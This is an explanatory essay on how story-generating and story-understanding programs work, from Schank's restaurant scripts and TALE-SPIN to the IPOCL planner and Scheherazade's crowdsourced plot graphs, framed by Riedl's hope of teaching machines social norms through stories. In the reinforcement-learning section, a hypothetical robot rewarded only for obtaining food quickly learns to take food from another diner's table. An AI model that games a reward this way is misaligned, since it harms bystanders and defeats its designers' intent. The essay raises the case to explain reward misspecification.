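# Computational narrative intelligence: how machines make and understand stories, and whether stories can teach them social norms

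## What narrative intelligence means for a machine

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, defined narrative intelligence in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016) as the ability to craft, tell, understand and respond emotionally to stories. Researchers in computational narrative intelligence try to give computers some or all of this ability. They have written programs that invent fairy tales and game plots, answer questions about a story, or turn sports results into news reports. Stories convey much of what a society expects of its members, mostly without stating it, and some researchers hope that machines could pick up those expectations by learning from stories.

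The phrase "narrative intelligence" is older than Riedl's definition, and it first described people. Mateas and Sengers (1999), in *Narrative Intelligence*, took it from David Blair and Tom Meyer as a name for the human ability to organise experience into narrative form. Their example is a two-year-old who shouted "Phoebe! Pizza!" when Phoebe Sengers and the pizza delivery man happened to arrive together. A group of researchers at the MIT Media Lab, led by Michael Travers and Marc Davis, used the same phrase for their area of work. When the phrase means a human ability, a computer can support that ability without having it, for instance by behaving in ways that people can easily read as a story. Riedl's definition requires the machine itself to have the ability, which is a harder task.

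### The four abilities

Crafting a story means deciding what happens in it. A program writing a story about a first date at the cinema must choose events (John buys tickets, the couple find their seats, the film starts) and put them in a plausible order. It should also include something that makes the date worth hearing about.

In later lecture slides, *Automated Story Generation as a Lens for Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, Riedl describes telling a story as carefully sequencing words to achieve an effect, such as entertaining or teaching. His example is a famous six-word story, "For sale: baby shoes. Never worn." To tell a story like that, a machine would have to choose which event to leave out and predict with reasonable confidence that readers would infer it.

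Understanding is the unpacking that the reader does. In another example from Riedl's slides, John orders food in a restaurant and sees his old friend Sally across the room. They put their tables together, and later they pay and leave. Any reader concludes that both of them ate and that Sally was also a customer, though the text states neither. Mateas and Sengers report that builders of story-understanding systems usually test understanding by having the system answer questions whose answers the story does not state, or paraphrase or summarise the story.

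Judging by Riedl's examples, a machine could have the last ability, responding emotionally, without having feelings itself. He wants a computer to predict how people will react to a story, so that it does not upset them by accident and can perhaps one day create pleasure or suspense on purpose.

### Plot, telling and script

An event is one thing that happens in a story, such as "John orders food", however a writer words it. The plot is the ordered sequence of events, not the words that tell it. Literary theorists have long drawn a similar line between *fabula*, the events in chronological and causal order, and *sujet*, the story as the audience receives it. According to *Computational Narratology*, an entry in the Living Handbook of Narratology, most story generators build the fabula first and produce the sujet as their final output. The entry quotes the novelist E. M. Forster: "The king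 died and the queen died of grief." Another author could open with the queen's funeral and reveal the king's death on the last page without changing the plot. The distinction is useful for judging machines, because a program can write smooth sentences about a plot that makes no sense, or tell a sound plot in stiff prose.

Forster's sentence also depends on what the reader already knows. A child knows at once why the queen was upset, but it is difficult to give a computer enough knowledge to work that out. In the 1970s Roger Schank of Yale University proposed that people might hold some of this knowledge as scripts. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, he defined a script as a chain of causes and effects that describes "the normal sequence of things in a familiar situation". His restaurant script, written from the customer's point of view, has four scenes, in which each action makes the next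 one possible. The customer enters, finds a table and sits down; reads the menu and orders; receives the food and eats it; asks for the check, tips, pays and leaves.

Schank's script helps a reader fill gaps in a story. A reader who learns only that John went into a restaurant and found his hamburger tasteless can infer that he sat down, ordered and was served. The script also explains why a writer can mention "the waitress" without introducing her, since the word "restaurant" already implies one. Scripts can branch. In a cafeteria the customer picks up the food instead of ordering it, and some customers put the meal on a bill. Schank thought that the branches meet again at the events that define the situation, which for a restaurant are eating and paying.

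Psychologists soon tested whether people share such scripts. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) asked Stanford undergraduates to list about twenty actions that people generally perform in a familiar situation. The 33 students who described a restaurant visit mentioned 730 actions in total, and only four of those were mentioned by just one student. When the researchers split the group in half, the two halves mentioned particular actions with very similar frequency (a correlation of 0.88). In other experiments, people who had read a story based on a script tended to remember reading actions that the script implied but the story left out. Students at one university are a narrow sample, as the researchers acknowledge, so the agreement may be weaker across a society and weaker still between societies.

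In the same study, the researchers first asked students for a "completely common, boring story" about a lecture or a visit to the doctor. The students instead wrote interesting stories about boring lectures, or complained about the wait at the doctor's. Their answers converged only when the instructions asked for a list of routine actions. People who think they are telling a story describe unusual events, so anyone collecting scripts has to ask for the routine ones.

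### Tacit knowledge, norms and values

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but find hard to state as rules. The standard examples come from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that he knew how to ride a bicycle and how to swim but could not say how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. Much social knowledge is also tacit. A diner can list the steps of a restaurant visit but would struggle to write down how long to look at a stranger at the next table, or how annoyed to sound about a cold soup. Riedl is interested in stories because he thinks they convey such knowledge by example, to people who have had no training in how to decode it.

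A social norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave in a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses tooth brushing to distinguish norms from mere regularities. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do it whether or not others did, so the habit does not depend on expectations. The entry also describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm because they prefer to conform if they believe both that others will conform and that others think people ought to.

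A script therefore includes behavior that no norm requires, and it can miss norms that exist. At least a quarter of the students who described a lecture for Bower and colleagues mentioned daydreaming, alongside listening to the professor. Both are common, but students are only supposed to listen. A norm can also be hard to see in what people do. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people hunted alone so that nobody would be there to claim a share of the prey. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, even though avoiding that norm shaped how they hunted.

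Values are broader than norms. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as beliefs about desirable goals, and Schwartz (2022) explains that they apply across actions and situations, while a norm usually concerns a specific one. Tipping the waiter is a norm that holds only in restaurants and only in some countries, whereas benevolence, one of the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory, applies in all parts of a person's life. People also rank their values and act on the ranking when two of them conflict. A single story can show a norm at work, but to learn a value, a machine would have to generalise over many situations and find out how people rank that value against others. The distinction is easy to miss in this field, since Riedl often writes of "values" where his example, such as eating at a restaurant, is closer to a norm. It matters for value alignment, the effort to make a machine's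 goals and conduct agree with human values, because a machine could follow every rule of restaurant etiquette and still have poor goals.

### Two ways in which machines learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, to collect as much numerical reward as it can by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a *state*, meaning its current situation. It takes an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that depends on how the designer has scored the outcome. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, often written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

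r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a designer sends a simulated robot into a restaurant, gives it ten points for obtaining food and takes off one point for every minute that passes. The best policy may well be to lift a plate from somebody's table. The robot has learned exactly what the numbers rewarded, and no number stood for ordering, waiting or paying.

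A language model learns from text. It is a neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function, that engineers train to predict the next word. Riedl's slides write this as

Pr(wordₙ | wordₙ₋ₖ, …, wordₙ₋₂, wordₙ₋₁; θ)

which is the probability of the nth word given the k words before it, where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Training changes θ so that the words which really did come next in the training text receive a higher probability. To write, the program draws a word from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The formula has no term for an event, a character or a goal. Whatever such a model learns about plots or about good manners, it learns on the way to predicting words.

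### Riedl's case for machines that know stories

When Riedl wrote his position paper, Siri and Cortana were familiar examples of artificial intelligence, and he found them alien. He thought their failures often came from an inability to understand what people were trying to do, or why. He expected narrative intelligence to help with this and to have many other uses. Programs could write endless serial novels or television scripts to suit one person's taste, and generate unlimited practice scenarios for people in training. Investigators could use them to propose sequences of events that nobody had witnessed. A virtual health coach could build rapport by telling short invented anecdotes. A machine could also explain its decisions as a narrative, including what would have happened in different circumstances. Riedl hypothesized that people without technical training would find such explanations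 easier to follow, and his later slides cite work from 2019 in which users seemed to prefer them.

He also listed four obstacles, all concerning the domain model, which describes the characters, places and possible events in a story generator's world and the rules linking them. Programmers had mostly written domain models by hand, and Riedl wanted machines to learn them from collections of stories.

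Stories are hard for machines to understand partly because writers leave out whatever they assume their readers already know. Machines also lack the common sense that people build up over a lifetime of experience. Riedl suggested that pictures and video might supply some of it, such as the fact that people kick balls and not bricks. Stories are also full of metaphor and metonymy (saying "the crown" for the king), and a program that takes these figures of speech literally will learn nonsense.

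The last of Riedl's four obstacles was creativity. The space of possible stories is vast, and a good one is more than an average of earlier ones. Events also depend on others from much earlier in the plot, so a program cannot choose the next event by looking only at the present one. Riedl observed that neural networks trained on stories had not written good ones, because they lacked data and human stories are so complex. He wrote this before the large language models of the following years, and his description of this obstacle is now the most dated of the four.

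The paper's most ambitious part concerns machine enculturation, which means instilling a society's norms, customs, values and etiquette in a machine. Riedl argued that such a machine would relate to people more readily and would avoid harming them, physically or psychologically, or disrupting social life. Ideally, he wrote, "humanity would come with a user manual" for a computer to scan. No such manual exists, and he considered it intractable to write out by hand a full set of values or rewards for anything as complex as the real world. The restaurant robot's designer, for example, can add penalties for taking other people's plates, jumping the queue and shouting at the cook, and there will always be more to add. But societies do have their collected stories. Some are told expressly to teach, such as the one in which the young George Washington confesses to chopping down a cherry tree. Others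 are plain entertainment, but in Riedl's view their protagonists still live within the values of the culture the stories come from.

He compared stories with the more usual way of teaching by example, in which a person demonstrates a task in the environment where the machine will work. Stories can be more general than demonstrations, and they can state what a character is thinking, which a demonstration hides. But they also include actions the machine cannot perform, skip steps, and jump backwards and forwards in time.

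The argument has two weaknesses. First, protagonists do not always behave well. Macbeth murders his king, and a learner that took him as a model would need some way to tell that the play does not recommend murder. Second, as Riedl himself acknowledges, stories rarely make their values explicit, so he expected that a computer would probably need to understand narrative as well as a human does to extract them. That requirement is demanding, which weakens the hope that stories will be a practical shortcut. His evidence in 2016 was a single technique, developed with Brent Harrison, in which an agent learns from simple stories written by paid members of the public. The technique underlies the Quixote system, and Riedl claimed only that it was a proof of concept.

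### Winston's claim, and a doubt about learning from text

Riedl borrowed part of his motivation from MIT's Patrick Winston. In *The Strong Story Hypothesis and the Directed Perception Hypothesis* (2011), Winston proposed that the mechanisms that let humans tell, understand and recombine stories are what separate human intelligence from that of other primates. He drew on the archaeological record as interpreted by the paleoanthropologist Ian Tattersall, who holds that humans began to think in symbols rather suddenly, some 50,000 to 70,000 years ago. Winston conjectured that the new ability to combine concepts let people describe events, then string events into stories, then recombine old stories into ones that nobody had witnessed. The paper contains no experiment that compares humans with other primates. Riedl's paraphrase goes further than the original by claiming that artificial intelligences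 that are not human-like also lack the ability.

Winston's second hypothesis was that much common sense comes from perceiving real or imagined scenes. When a friend told him never to wear gloves while using a table saw, he was puzzled until he pictured a glove catching in the blade. People, he wrote, "know a lot we have never been told", and much of it is probably not written down, so a machine taught only from text could miss it. He thought the two hypotheses were inseparable because a system that handled stories without any link to perception might look quite intelligent but depend too heavily on what others had put into words.

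If Winston is right, a machine that only reads will always be missing something, and it is unclear how much of social life that includes. Researchers can approach this through narrower questions. Does a machine get its sequences of events from a programmer who writes them in, from strangers paid to describe familiar situations, or from a huge body of ordinary text? How much of a story does it understand if it can continue the story correctly but has never sat in a restaurant? Once it has learned that customers pay before they leave, has it also learned that they should?

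## Stories from hand-written rules, and the cost of writing them

In the earliest story programs, a programmer wrote in all the information the program had about its world. One such program was TALE-SPIN, which invents short fables about talking animals. James Meehan wrote it in the mid-1970s as a doctoral student of Schank's at Yale. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson were then working out how a computer could use characters' plans and goals to understand stories. Meehan recalled on the blog Grand Text Auto in 2006 that he had realised the same plans and goals could also be used to generate stories.

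### A bear, a bird and some honey

The full TALE-SPIN is probably lost, according to a post on Grand Text Auto (2007). But Meehan also published a miniature version, which Sack (1992) rewrote in the programming language Common Lisp as *Micro-Talespin*. The code is short enough to follow by hand.

Its world contains a bear called Joe in his cave, a bird called Irving in an oak tree, honey in an elm tree and a worm in the ground. The program keeps a separate record of what each character knows. Only Irving knows where the honey is, and only Joe knows where the worm is. Other facts concern species (bears eat honey, berries and fish, and birds eat worms) and relationships, such as whether Joe thinks that Irving likes him, dominates him or deceives him. In one sample story, the program applies its rules to a situation in which Joe is hungry, the two animals like each other, and Joe does not expect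 Irving to deceive him.

1. A hungry character adopts the goal of not being hungry. To reach it, he must get some food that his species eats, and eat it. The program tries a bear's foods in order, starting with honey.
2. To get an object when he knows of no owner, a character finds out where it is, goes there and takes it. Joe does not know where the honey is, so finding out becomes a new goal.
3. To find something out, a character persuades somebody to tell him. Joe knows where Irving is and counts him as a friend, so he chooses Irving.
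4. There are three ways to persuade, and the program tries them in a fixed order: offer food, ask, threaten. Joe can offer food only if he trusts Irving and does not already want that food for himself. Both conditions hold, so he walks to the oak tree and offers a worm in return for the location of the honey.
5. A character who is willing to deceive accepts such an offer and then breaks his promise. One who likes the other animal accepts and keeps it, and anyone else refuses. Irving likes Joe, so he agrees.
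6. Joe now needs a worm, and the rule for getting an object applies again. This time he knows the place. He fetches the worm and hands it over, and Irving tells him that the honey is in the elm tree.
7. Joe goes to the elm tree, takes the honey and eats it, which removes his hunger.

As these events occur, the program prints them as flat English sentences. Fisher's *Lecture on AI Story Telling*, for students at Vanderbilt University, gives a variant in which Irving has the honey himself. It ends, "He gave it to Irving, and Irving gave Joe some honey."

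The plot changes when the characters' relationships change. If Joe dislikes Irving and is willing to deceive him, Joe tricks him. In another sample story, Irving is thirsty and does not know where to find water. He thinks Joe is deceitful and neither likes nor dominates him, which rules out bargaining and asking, so he threatens Joe and then hits him. Any blow is fatal in this world, so Joe dies.

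Meehan had in effect written a small code of manners. *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN* (Dehn, 1981) describes a rule that let Joe ask a friend for a favor outright but, if the relationship was cooler, made him feel obliged to offer something in return, such as a worm. These are recognisably social norms, but the miniature program treats them only as conditions for choosing a method. Its rules list a threat after an offer but do not treat it as worse.

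The full program could let the reader make some decisions. Wardrip-Fruin (2008) explains in *EP 5.2* that the reader picks the characters, and each choice runs a procedure that creates a basic set of facts about that character. This produced many combinations that Meehan had not planned for, and some went wrong. Futility Closet's *Modern Literature* (2012) quotes a run from Meehan's 1980 book in which a character called Henry tries to get some cheese from himself. Henry decides not to trick himself, remembers that he is in a position of dominance over himself, and offers to bring himself a worm. The program had evidently applied its persuasion rules with Henry in both roles, and no rule prevented it.

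### Planning backwards from the ending

In a simulation like TALE-SPIN, the characters act on their own goals and the author has little control over how the story turns out. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2010) instead uses planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that searches for a sequence of actions leading from one state of the world to another. A human author supplies the starting state, the ending and a list of possible actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it can happen, and *effects*, which become true afterwards. For a knight to slay a monster, both must be alive and in the same place, and afterwards the monster is dead.

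The planner works back from the ending. In the story that Riedl and Young used for their experiment, loosely based on *Aladdin*, the ending must have King Jafar and Jasmine married and a genie dead. Jafar and Jasmine must love each other before they can marry, and at the start Jasmine does not love Jafar. The planner looks for an action that makes her love him, and finds a spell that the genie can cast. The genie has to come out of a magic lamp first, so Jafar needs the lamp. A dragon has it, so somebody must kill the dragon and take the lamp, which the knight Aladdin can do. The search continues until every precondition is met by an earlier action or by the starting state.

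Whenever the planner matches an effect to a precondition, it records a causal link, which can be written

s₁ —p→ s₂

where step s₁ makes the condition p true and step s₂ needs p. The links also help the planner to find conflicts. A dead genie casts no spells, for example, so a plan in which Aladdin kills the genie too early would undo a condition that the spell needs. The planner repairs such a plan by changing the order of the steps, here by putting the killing after the spell.

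A plan can be sound in this sense and still make a bad story. If the author wants an ending in which the king is dead and the princess is locked in a tower, a planner can have the princess kill the king and then lock herself in the tower. Both actions are possible, but a reader would have no idea why she took them. Riedl and Young give a better version, in which the princess and a knight fall in love, the king proposes, she refuses, he locks her in the tower and the knight kills him. An ordinary planner does not favor this version, since the two-step plan already reaches the ending. The author could forbid princesses to kill kings, but this would also exclude a good story in which the king attacks her first.

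The author and the characters want different things. The author wants the princess in the tower and the king dead, but the princess and the king probably don't. Riedl and Young's planner, IPOCL (Intent-based Partial Order Causal Link), addresses this by changing when a plan counts as complete. An ordinary plan is complete when every precondition holds and no step undoes a condition that a later step needs. IPOCL also requires every action to serve a goal of the character who performs it, except for accidents, involuntary reactions and forces of nature.

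The goals need explaining too. IPOCL must find an earlier event with an effect of the form

intends(a, g)

which means that it would now be reasonable for character a to want g. The planner then records the character, the goal and the steps that he or she takes towards it in a structure called a frame of commitment. In the tower story, the princess's refusal gives the king a reason to want her locked up, and locking her up achieves his goal. If the planner cannot connect an action to any such goal, it abandons that version of the plan and tries another.

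To test whether readers benefit, Riedl and Young gave the same *Aladdin* world to IPOCL and to an ordinary planner. In the ordinary planner's story, Aladdin kills the dragon, brings the lamp to Jafar and later kills the genie, all for no stated reason. IPOCL's story has the same events and adds reasons for them. Jafar orders Aladdin, who is loyal to him, to fetch the lamp, and the genie frightens Aladdin, who then wants it dead.

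Thirty-two computer science undergraduates took part for extra course credit. They read a story and rated possible answers to questions about why characters did things, from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). One question was "Why did Aladdin slay the dragon?", and a possible answer was that Jafar had ordered him to get the lamp. QUEST, an existing psychological model of how people answer questions about stories, predicted which answers readers would find good or poor if they understood the characters' goals.

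Answers that the model classed as good received an average rating of 3.20 for IPOCL's story and 2.99 for the ordinary planner's. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p < 0.0585). Answers classed as poor averaged 1.19 and 1.30, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). Both differences were in the direction the researchers had predicted, but they were only about a fifth and a tenth of a point on a four-point scale.

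Riedl and Young call this strong evidence that IPOCL's story helped readers understand the characters' goals. That seems generous to me, because they compared only two stories, and IPOCL's was longer. Its text also stated several goals outright, in sentences such as "Aladdin wants the genie to die", so readers did not have to infer them. Riedl and Young acknowledge both problems but doubt that either changed the result. They also point out that IPOCL cannot produce a story in which a character fails to achieve a goal, which excludes much comedy and tragedy.

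### Filling in what a story leaves out

Other programs at Yale used hand-written knowledge to read stories. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) presented SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, which used scripts to understand simple texts. *What Makes SAM Run?* (Lehnert) includes one of the stories SAM processed. In it, John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and gives him a menu. The waiter comes to the table and John orders lobster. He is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes.

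SAM answered "Lobster" when asked what John ate and "John" when asked who paid the bill, although the story does not mention him eating or paying.

It could do this because the restaurant script already contained the missing steps. SAM converted each sentence into a coded representation of its meaning, looked for the matching event in the script, and joined the matched events using the script's chain of causes and effects. In the script, the customer eats and asks for the check between being served and leaving a tip, so SAM added both events to its record of the story. To answer a question, it searched the completed record. When asked what happened when John ate the lobster, SAM followed the chain from that point to the next event the story mentioned. Its answer was that John asked for the check, the waiter gave it to him, and John remembered the quick service and left a large tip.

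The script also helped SAM work out the point of a question. When asked "Did the waiter give John a menu?", it answered "No, the hostess gave John a menu." A bare "no" would have been correct but unhelpful. Lehnert's rule is to focus on whatever the script leaves open. Every customer expects to get a menu, but different people might bring it, so the question is probably about who did.

SAM's explanation of why John paid was "So he could leave." A person might have said that John owed the money. SAM's builders thought of a restaurant visit as an exchange of obligations, but they used that idea to predict the next sentence. Once John had ordered, the program predicted sentences about eating or paying, but not yet about leaving. Its script stored the order of events, and the obligations were useful only because they made some sequences more likely.

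SAM also needed the right script before it could fill any gaps. An early version had three, for riding a bus, riding a subway and going to a restaurant. In *Plans*, Schank and Abelson conceded that nobody could supply a script for every possible story. They imagined one for being pulled over for speeding, which would work well enough for someone who was often stopped. They assumed that everyone else must rely on more general ways of planning.

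### The price of the rules

Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, report that another researcher's simple model of restaurant behavior needed 87 rules, and that a simulation game about attending a prom needed more than 5,000. The rules in the two projects may not be comparable, so the ratio does not mean much. Still, a prom would be harder to model, because a restaurant visit mostly follows a fixed order, while what happens at a prom depends on who likes whom, who came with whom and what everybody else thinks about it. Even for a story about a bear getting honey from a bird, TALE-SPIN needed conditions about liking, dominance and deceit.

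Very little of this work carries over to the next situation. Someone who has finished the restaurant rules and wants a story about a visit to the dentist has to write most of the new rules from scratch. In *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Riedl, Li (2015) concludes that hand-written knowledge takes extensive expert labor and limits most systems to the few domains where somebody has supplied it.

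Hand-written scripts are also limited as a way to teach norms, because they contain only the customs that their programmers know and thought to include. SAM's builders acknowledged this, describing their scripts as what middle-class Americans commonly understand to happen in such places. Other people's customs would have needed other scripts, written by somebody who knew those customs.

### Learning events from ordinary text

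An obvious way to avoid writing the rules by hand is to have the machine learn from text. Text is plentiful, and much of it describes people doing things.

In 2008 Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky of Stanford University proposed a way to learn "narrative event chains" from news articles. They assumed that events involving the same person in a text probably belong together. In many articles, police arrest a man, prosecutors charge him and a jury convicts him. A program that keeps finding these verbs attached to the same person can group them into a chain and estimate their order, without being told what a trial is. Li and colleagues reproduce a criminal trial script adapted from Chambers and Jurafsky's later work. A trial is the kind of situation one would expect this method to learn, because newspapers often report trials but rarely describe an uneventful date at the cinema.

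Personal blogs looked more promising, since people use them to write about their own lives. In 2011 Andrew Gordon and colleagues searched millions of blog stories for causal relations, hoping that a collection that large would cover everyday situations. According to Li and colleagues, going from one million stories to ten million brought no statistically significant improvement. The method may already have extracted everything it could, or the other nine million stories may have left out the same things as the first million. Language models have since learned far more about everyday events from much larger collections of text, using a different method.

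Li and colleagues saw several obstacles for the methods available in 2012. The situation has to appear in the text. A single text may mix several situations, so the program has to work out which events belong to which. Computers also had difficulty parsing unrestricted language. Better language processing would have helped with some of this, but it could not recover events the writer left out.

How often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens, a problem that Jonathan Gordon (not the Gordon of the blog study) and Benjamin Van Durme called reporting bias in 2013. Somebody describing a dinner out will mention the cold soup or the couple who got engaged at the next table, but not that she sat on a chair, and probably not that she paid. A newspaper report of a bank robbery will give the sum stolen and the color of the getaway car, but omit that the robber came in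 through the door and that the other customers were standing in line. A program that took such texts at face value would conclude that people seldom pay for dinner and that banks are often robbed.

Bower and colleagues' students had the same habit even when asked to be boring, and bloggers, who choose what to post, have even less reason to be dull. The habit is a particular problem for teaching machines norms from text. Nobody writes about diners who pay, but a diner who runs off without paying may get into the local paper. The newspaper story does contain a clue to the norm, especially if the restaurant called the police, but a program that only counts events will miss it.

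Some researchers tried sources other than news and blogs. Instruction websites such as wikiHow describe procedures step by step, but Li and colleagues found that these sites covered the most common situations poorly and used language too complex for the available software. The LifeNet project collected 600,000 statements about everyday life from the general public, but its creators said that this approach tended to give spotty coverage. For *The Restaurant Game*, Jeff Orkin and Deb Roy learned a model of restaurant behavior from records of what people did in a virtual restaurant instead of from text. The records included steps that a writer would skip, but only because the game already had a fixed set of actions to record. Li and colleagues wanted a method that could start without such a list, so they paid strangers to write down the obvious steps.

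## How Scheherazade learns the order of events from people's stories

Li and colleagues collected stories from strangers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Each worker received a short description of a situation, such as a date at a movie theater, and wrote a story of 10 to 20 sentences about it. From a batch of these stories, a program called Scheherazade works out which events belong to the situation, what order they come in, and which of them cannot happen in the same story. *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl, 2012) introduced the program as a way to build interactive stories about any topic. Li's thesis gives the fullest account of how it learns.

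### Collecting the stories

Workers had to limit each sentence to one activity and one verb, with no conditionals or compound sentences, so that the software of the time could process their stories. They used character names supplied by the researchers, so the program never had to work out who "she" was. The researchers advised against direct speech because a sentence like "John said 'pass me the salt'" has two verbs. They asked for the past tense because the parser, the software that analyses grammar, sometimes mistook a present-tense verb such as "purchase" for a noun.

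Li paid between 60 cents and a dollar for each story he accepted, and nothing for a story that broke too many of the rules. In his experience, 60 to 80 stories were enough to learn a situation with 40 to 50 events, so the stories for one situation cost roughly $36 to $80. That is very little compared with the work of writing 5,000 rules about a prom by hand, though it leaves out the researchers' own time. *Procedural Content Generation via Machine Learning (PCGML)* (2017) points out that hiring writers also gave the researchers simple language and the exact setting they wanted.

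But each new situation needs a new batch of stories. *proScript* (2021), a later project in which language models generated scripts, notes that an earlier collection of a thousand stories by paid writers covered only ten situations, too few for models to learn scripts from. *Aligning Script Events with Narrative Texts* (2017) was more encouraging. Its models learned from a small number of examples by paid workers and still matched sentences to script events better than two simpler methods. That task is easier, though, because the situation is known in advance.

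Stories about the same situation can differ widely. Li gives two examples, both about a bank robbery. In one, John walks into the bank, goes up to the counter, pulls out a gun and asks Sally for the money. Sally starts to cry, and the police arrive, handcuff John and take him away. In the other, Sally is standing behind a counter when John comes in. She says hello, and he hands her a note and shows her a gun. She reads the note, opens the cash register, puts money into a bag, triggers the silent alarm and hands him the bag. John thanks her and leaves.

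Li describes the stories as a way to access people's real-world experience and cultural conventions. Most of these writers have presumably never robbed a bank, so their stories about robberies must draw mostly on convention. Scheherazade therefore learns how people expect a situation to go, which may differ from how it usually goes.

Even under these rules, people skipped obvious steps. When they described a restaurant visit, they tended to mention either finding a table or sitting down, but not both. In his final round, Li gave this pair in the instructions as an example of what not to leave out, which helped only a little.

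### What the program has to build

The result of the learning is a plot graph. Li defines it as a list of five sets:

G = ⟨E, P, Mₓ, Eₒ, E꜀⟩

E is the set of events. P is the set of precedence relations, which are ordered pairs of events. If (a, b) is in P, then a always happens before b, though other events may come between them. Mₓ is the set of mutual exclusions, pairs of events that never happen in the same story. Eₒ and E꜀ are the optional events and the events conditional on them, which handle a case described below. In a drawing, each precedence relation is an arrow, and the arrows must not form a loop, because an event in a loop would have to come before itself.

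Here is a small plot graph, drawn by hand from the two robbery stories, with some of their sentences left out. Downward arrows show precedence relations, and an x marks a mutual exclusion.

```
                  John enters the bank
                           |
                           v
                  John approaches Sally
                    |               |
                    v               v
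   John pulls out a gun  <--x-->  John hands Sally a note
            |                               |
            v                               v
   John asks for the money        Sally puts money in a bag
            |                               |
            v                               v
   Police take John away <--x-->  John leaves the bank
```

Scheherazade groups "John walked into the bank" and "John entered the bank" into one event, and "John went up to the counter" and "John approached Sally" into another. Mutual exclusion between events serves the same purpose as the branches in Schank's restaurant script.

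Two stories are far too few for a real graph, because they don't rule out that a robber who uses a note always escapes and one who asks aloud always goes to jail. A person would guess that the silent alarm in one story could bring the police who appear in the other, but a program that only records order has no basis for connecting them. In the graph that Scheherazade learned from 60 robbery stories, the gun and the note are again two variations on the crime, and arrest and escape are alternative endings.

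Designers of interactive dramas had drawn similar graphs by hand for years. Scheherazade extracts one from several hundred sentences written by people who never saw one another's work.

### Grouping sentences into events

Before Scheherazade can order events, it has to recognise when two people have described the same event. To do this, it compares every pair of sentences. A parser breaks each sentence into grammatical relations, such as those between a verb and its subject or object, and the program then compares relations of the same type.

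It scores the words in each relation with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Two words count as more alike if the narrowest category that contains both is a rare one, so sharing the category "firearm" counts for more than sharing the category "object". The program pairs up the relations of the two sentences in the way that gives the highest total, and calculates

similarity = (Σ w·s) / (Σ w) + λ·t

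where s is the similarity of the words in a matched pair of relations and w is a weight that shrinks with distance from the sentence's main verb. Relations attached directly to the verb have a weight of 1. If both relations are one step further away, the weight drops to about 0.67, because details buried deep in a sentence usually matter less.

The term t measures how close the two sentences' positions are, as percentages of the way through their respective stories, and λ is usually between 0.15 and 0.3. This helps tell repeated actions apart. On a movie date, John may wait in line for tickets and later for popcorn. The two sentences can be nearly identical, but the one about tickets usually comes earlier.

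Scheherazade then groups the sentences with OPTICS, an existing clustering algorithm. OPTICS treats each sentence as a point, with similar sentences close together. It visits the points one at a time, each time choosing the unvisited point that is easiest to reach, and records the length of each step. The steps are short within a group of similar sentences. A long step means that the algorithm has left a group, either for another group or for a stray sentence.

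A chart of the steps therefore has a valley for each group, and the program turns valleys that are deep enough and fairly flat at the bottom into events. OPTICS counts a step as short only if enough sentences are nearby, so that a couple of similar sentences don't form an event of their own. The program discards sentences outside the valleys. These often describe the scene or express one writer's unusual idea.

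Li and colleagues tested this in 2012 on 30 stories about a fast-food restaurant and 68 about a movie date. They sorted the sentences into events by hand and then compared the program's groups with their own. The F1 score combines precision, which falls when the program groups sentences that do not belong together, and recall, which falls when it fails to group sentences that do. A perfect score is 1. Scheherazade scored 0.772 on the restaurant stories and 0.690 on the movie dates. Without the information about position, it scored 0.746 and 0.631.

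*Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, by Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, describes an earlier version that used a different clustering algorithm. That version scored 0.775 on 30 stories about restaurants and 0.679 on 38 about movie dates. Changing the algorithm therefore made little difference to the scores, although the researchers had tuned the older version's settings to each set of stories.

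Li later extended the test to nine situations. In the table, "stray sentences" are those he could not assign to any event when he sorted them by hand.

| Situation | Stories | Events | Stray sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food restaurant | 30 | 21 | 3% | 0.880 | 0.688 | 0.772 |
| Movie date | 78 | 56 | 21% | 0.908 | 0.590 | 0.715 |
| Bank robbery | 60 | 44 | 23% | 0.851 | 0.586 | 0.694 |
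| Buying medicine at a pharmacy | 69 | 58 | 17% | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.617 |
| Wedding proposal | 37 | 26 | 50% | 0.637 | 0.541 | 0.585 |
| Airport procedures | 61 | 49 | 27% | 0.798 | 0.437 | 0.562 |
| Wife discovers an affair | 79 | 59 | 40% | 0.815 | 0.404 | 0.541 |
| Pumping gas | 59 | 41 | 7% | 0.672 | 0.422 | 0.519 |
| Making coffee | 36 | 35 | 42% | 0.633 | 0.362 | 0.460 |

Recall is below 0.6 for every situation except the restaurant. Li argues that precision matters more, and I think he is right, since a misplaced sentence gives the program false evidence, while a missing one only leaves it with less evidence.

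Li attributes the poor results for coffee and wedding proposals to many stray sentences and few stories. That does not explain the poor result for pumping gas, which had 59 stories and hardly any stray sentences. The cause there may be that most events were small. Only three events each made up more than 5% of the sentences, and twelve each made up less than 1%, or a handful of sentences. He also tried a probabilistic clustering method, which had a lower F1 score in eight of the nine situations.

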